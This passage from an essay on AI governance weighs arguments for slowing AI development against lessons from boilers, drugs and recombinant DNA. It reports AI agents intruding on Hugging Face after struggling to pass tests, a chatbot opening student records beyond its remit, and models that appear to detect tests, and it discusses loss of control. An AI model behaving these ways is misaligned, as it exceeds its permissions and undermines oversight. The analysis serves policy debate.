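Ordinary use also reveals little about failures that occur only under unusual conditions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after hundreds of them had exchanged messages about tests they were struggling to pass. A billion people asking a chatbot for recipes and essays would not reproduce those conditions. Even heavy use may not reveal a rare, catastrophic failure before it causes serious harm.

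Releasing a product quickly exposes its faults sooner. This is a good reason not to hold back ordinary products whose faults are mild and easy to see, but a much weaker reason to hurry the release of agents that can operate important computer systems.

### Does caution already slow adoption?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that much of the necessary slowing happens anyway, because safety already limits the speed of AI wherever mistakes could do serious harm. The program AlphaZero could learn chess in hours by playing against itself because losing a game hurt nobody. Driverless cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers could expand testing only gradually. They also cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous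 reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but performed much worse in hospitals, which gives other hospitals a reason to be careful.

Organisations also need time to change how they work. Electric power did little to raise measured productivity until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too. They think a product that anyone can try for free may still take years to become part of serious work.

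Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when developers build it, so the speed of capability growth matters less than what happens afterwards.

Waymo's careful expansion fits this account well, but other industries did not slow down in time. American utilities ordered dozens of large reactors before anyone had run one, and steamboat owners adopted high-pressure engines long before they understood why boilers burst. Caution slows adoption most reliably when the person deciding also bears the risk or answers to someone who does.

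The Hugging Face intrusion is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor, because it involved a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. They could reply that connecting an agent to real computer systems is already deployment. That is reasonable, but it means a company can deploy a dangerous system inside its own offices, where no cautious hospital or customer can refuse it.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge another limit, which is that criminals who use AI do not have to wait for an organisation to change its working methods. Their answer is resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They want governments to help hospitals, schools and power companies find weaknesses in their software, and to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They think restricting models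 would gain only a few months, because rivals catch up and users can download capable models. They also point to American restrictions on encryption software in the 1990s. The government later abandoned the restrictions, and encryption went on to protect online shopping and banking.

Resilience would help whatever the pace of AI, but it takes time to build. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders longer to prepare. A few extra months could matter a lot to a hospital that is still repairing its systems.

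### Amodei's case for pacing

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, favours pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. Second, the Hugging Face intrusion had shown what a group of badly aligned agents might attempt. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

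Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently as agents and researchers would have had little to study. The older cases partly support him. Engineers at Farnborough, for example, found the Comet's weakness because they had a real Comet to test in a water tank.

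How much people could learn in a year or two depends on how long each learning cycle takes. Two years would allow one 24-month cycle, or about 16 cycles of 44 days, the time it took to revise the polio vaccine rules. Time would also achieve little without investigators and people with the power to act on their findings. American factory owners had decades to make their boilers safer, and many did not.

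*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, a limit on AI's role in improving itself, and pacing. Under the limit, a company would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

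Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was to last at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No security incident had prompted the delay.

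### How much time a waiting period buys

A 60-day wait delays research by less than 60 days, because staff can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 20% faster, staff would do in 60 days with the old model what they could do in 50 with the new one, so the company would lose about ten days. These losses accumulate over several model generations, and each delay also postpones the next improvement.

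The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, has built a model of this process. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the model to estimate how Amodei's proposals would affect two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses it for a third milestone, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

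| Policy | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. All the estimates depend on the AI Futures Project's work, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

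If they are roughly right, a 60-day wait gains about a third of a year. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals in their current form would not gain the year or two he wants. Amodei could reply that the waiting period is only one of his five proposals and that the agency could extend it. In that case, the agency's judgement and its independence from the companies it regulates matter more than the initial number of days.

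Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Other research at Anthropic continues during the delay. Amodei nevertheless called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

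Both men could be right. A six-week delay may erase much of Anthropic's lead over a competitor but hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. Neither calculation includes the benefit Anthropic hoped for. If the delay prevents a thief from stealing the next model, it will have been worthwhile even if dangerous AI arrives no later.

### The case for many years

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. A US slowdown that long would outlast the US lead over China. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume work, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*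 also considers starting with domestic regulation.

The best argument for such a long delay is that the learning cycle works only if people survive the failure and can correct it. The makers of boilers, aircraft and vaccines could do this. If a superintelligent system escaped human control permanently, nobody could use the accident to design a better one. Researchers would have to understand the danger beforehand. Chemical engineers can do so by testing a small sample in a calorimeter, but AI researchers do not yet have an equally reliable test.

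Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. The historical record cannot settle that disagreement. Some industries needed decades to operate safely at scale, but no technology in the record had a first serious accident that ended all further learning.

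Slowing AI deployment through a treaty also has a discouraging precedent in the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, several of which discuss the plan. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China could object on the same grounds to an AI agreement that froze an American lead. But Hatz finds that a crisis can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible.

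Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, criticises Amodei from a position closer to Lifland's. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that good operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but doubts they will be enough for superintelligence. He thinks Anthropic's effort to lead on safety also encourages other companies to race.

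### Safety as an engineering problem

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is much less worried. In an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein in September 2026, he described AI safety as a matter of engineering that AI companies are well placed to handle, and thought that alarmism was harmful too, according to a summary by Maynard, who studies the risks of new technologies.

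Engineers solved most of the technical problems in the older industries. Boat owners adopted independent feed pumps before the 1852 Act took effect, and Bosch redesigned his ammonia reactors without waiting for a regulator. Companies also know their own products best. The investigators who examined OpenAI's agents needed OpenAI's records. Outsiders who slow a company down without understanding its systems may only delay repairs.

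Maynard has tested Huang's view against the European Environment Agency's case histories, looking for cases that support it as well as cases that count against it. He prepared the analysis with extensive help from an AI model. Asbestos is among the hardest cases to reconcile with Huang's view, because British inspectors seldom enforced the dust controls the law already required. Engineers had also warned of the dangers before the Three Mile Island and *Challenger* accidents.

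Huang is therefore right that companies must do most of the engineering, but technical skill does not ensure that they will report a fault or pay to correct it. His company, Nvidia, sells chips to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in rapid growth. That does not make him wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence from people without the same interest.

In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026), AI auditor Anna August proposes a way to learn faster without asking companies to slow down. August describes a university chatbot that was supposed to answer general questions about things like the academic calendar but had begun opening students' personal records. No harm followed, so this was a near miss. Engineers fixed the fault but recorded nothing, so other universities with similar chatbots could not learn from it.

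August proposes requiring developers to register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a legal deadline, and open their testing environments to independent auditors. She does not expect a pause, despite calls for a slowdown from the Vatican and more than 200 Nobel laureates, because no company or country can risk stopping first. Aviation's experience with near misses supports her approach. But reporting is only part of the learning cycle, because warnings also have to reach the people who need them.

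### Where the older industries are a poor guide

Every copy of an AI model has the same faults, so a record without failures can be misleading. Suppose 10,000 machines each have a one in 10,000 chance of failing on any day. If they fail independently, about one fails each day, and investigators soon have plenty of evidence. If one condition makes them all fail together, nothing goes wrong for about 27 years on average, and then all 10,000 fail at once. The average failure rate is the same in both cases. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that failures could become correlated in this way if important institutions depend on the same models. Comet airliners also shared a design flaw, but they crashed one at a time, and officials grounded the rest.

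Harm from AI may also spread further than it did in the older industries. A boiler explosion could destroy a factory and damage its neighbours, but it could not set off boilers in other cities. AI agents can reach computers anywhere on the internet, as the July incidents showed. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that severe disruption is very different from human extinction, and that each step from one to the other needs its own evidence. Real intrusions prompted Amodei's forecast of an internet-wide attack, but the forecast is a judgement about future systems.

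Tests are less dependable when a system can detect them, as some AI models appear to do. Whether a boiler failed under pressure did not depend on an inspector watching. Evidence from ordinary operation is therefore more valuable for AI, but also riskier to collect.

Other differences favour AI. A company can quickly correct a model that runs on its own computers, while Victorian inspectors had to visit boilers one by one. This could make the learning cycle much shorter, though not for copies that users have downloaded.

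AI could also speed up safety research, and it has already helped METR's investigators search records. But if AI speeds up safety work and the development of new models equally, the number of model generations per lesson stays the same. Some steps are also hard to speed up. Suppose a 24-month cycle consists of six months of technical investigation and 18 months of agreeing on a remedy and implementing it. If AI makes the investigation ten times faster, the cycle still takes more than 18 months. Amodei made a similar complaint in June 2026, that political institutions move far more slowly than AI.

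Competition could use up any time that safety work saves. Hatz describes a 2022 study in which Stafford and colleagues modelled a technology race and found that investing in safety could increase risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. They also found that races between closely matched competitors were particularly dangerous. Better safety tools may therefore need to come with some limit on the race.

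Hatz argues that a historical comparison can be useful even when two technologies differ greatly, because we can learn from finding out why an old policy would fail for AI. The older industries are a fairly good guide to how people report, investigate and correct failures, but a much weaker guide to how quickly a new model could cause harm.

### What delay costs

Drug regulators have long had to weigh the harm of approving a product too soon against the harm of making patients wait. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

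Critics soon argued that the new law did more harm than good. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half, and that patients had lost more than they gained. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and found that British patients received many useful drugs earlier. The American delay became known as the drug lag.

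Practolol, a heart drug, shows why the debate was hard to settle. British doctors could prescribe it from 1970, and a large trial suggested that it prevented some deaths after heart attacks, a benefit American patients went without. But it also damaged the eyes and abdominal lining of some patients, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. The American delay had protected patients from injuries that regulators had not known the drug could cause.

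Regulators can often identify a person injured by an approved drug, but nobody can name the patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived sooner. This gives regulators a reason to be too cautious. AI companies face a different pressure, because they earn money from each release and may not pay for all the harm that follows.

The United States later reduced the delay through a 1992 law. Drug companies paid fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and the agency agreed to meet deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that same year that drugs approved just before a deadline were several times more likely to leave the market for safety reasons. Hiring more reviewers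 probably did less harm than making them hurry. For AI, this favours paying for more evaluators before setting deadlines for their decisions.

Delaying AI could also cause deaths. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose a year's delay causes a million deaths, and a catastrophe would kill a billion people. The delay then saves lives on average if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Both death tolls are invented, and people who disagree about them can reach opposite conclusions from the same calculation. Delaying the most capable new models would cause fewer deaths if doctors and scientists could keep using existing ones.

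The comparison between AI and medicines is weakest on evidence. A drug trial can compare patients who receive a treatment with patients who do not, but nobody can run such a trial for a worldwide AI disaster. Most of a drug's harm also falls on people who took it, whereas the victims of an AI disaster might never have used AI.

### A pause that scientists chose

Biologists paused some of their own research in 1974. The biochemist Paul Berg had planned to put DNA from SV40, the monkey virus that had contaminated the polio vaccine, into a type of bacteria that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and increase people's risk of cancer. As methods for combining DNA from different species improved, other laboratories could attempt similar work.

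In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause certain experiments, including some with genes from cancer-causing viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. About seven months later, some 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules. The most worrying experiments would need secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not easily survive outside the lab. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines in 1976.

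Scientists spent the following years testing whether their fears had been justified. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. As such evidence accumulated, the NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

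James Watson, one of the letter's signatories, later thought the alarm had been a mistake. The disaster that Berg's colleagues feared never came, and later experiments suggest it was unlikely even without the rules. But the pause was short and covered only some experiments. The guidelines that followed lasted longer and were probably a greater burden, but officials loosened them when the evidence changed. This is a counterexample to the common objection to restraint that temporary limits inevitably become permanent.

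Restraint was easier for biologists in 1974 than it would be for AI companies. Relatively few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public money, and no industry yet had products to sell. Lotz notes that Amodei announced Anthropic's delay less than two weeks after the company went public. Its investors may tolerate a six-week delay more readily than one of several years.

Like the biologists' pause, Anthropic's waiting period restricts a particular use and lets other work continue. The biologists could also test their hazard in mice. AI companies could make a delay more useful by deciding beforehand which experiments to run and which results would justify ending or extending the delay.
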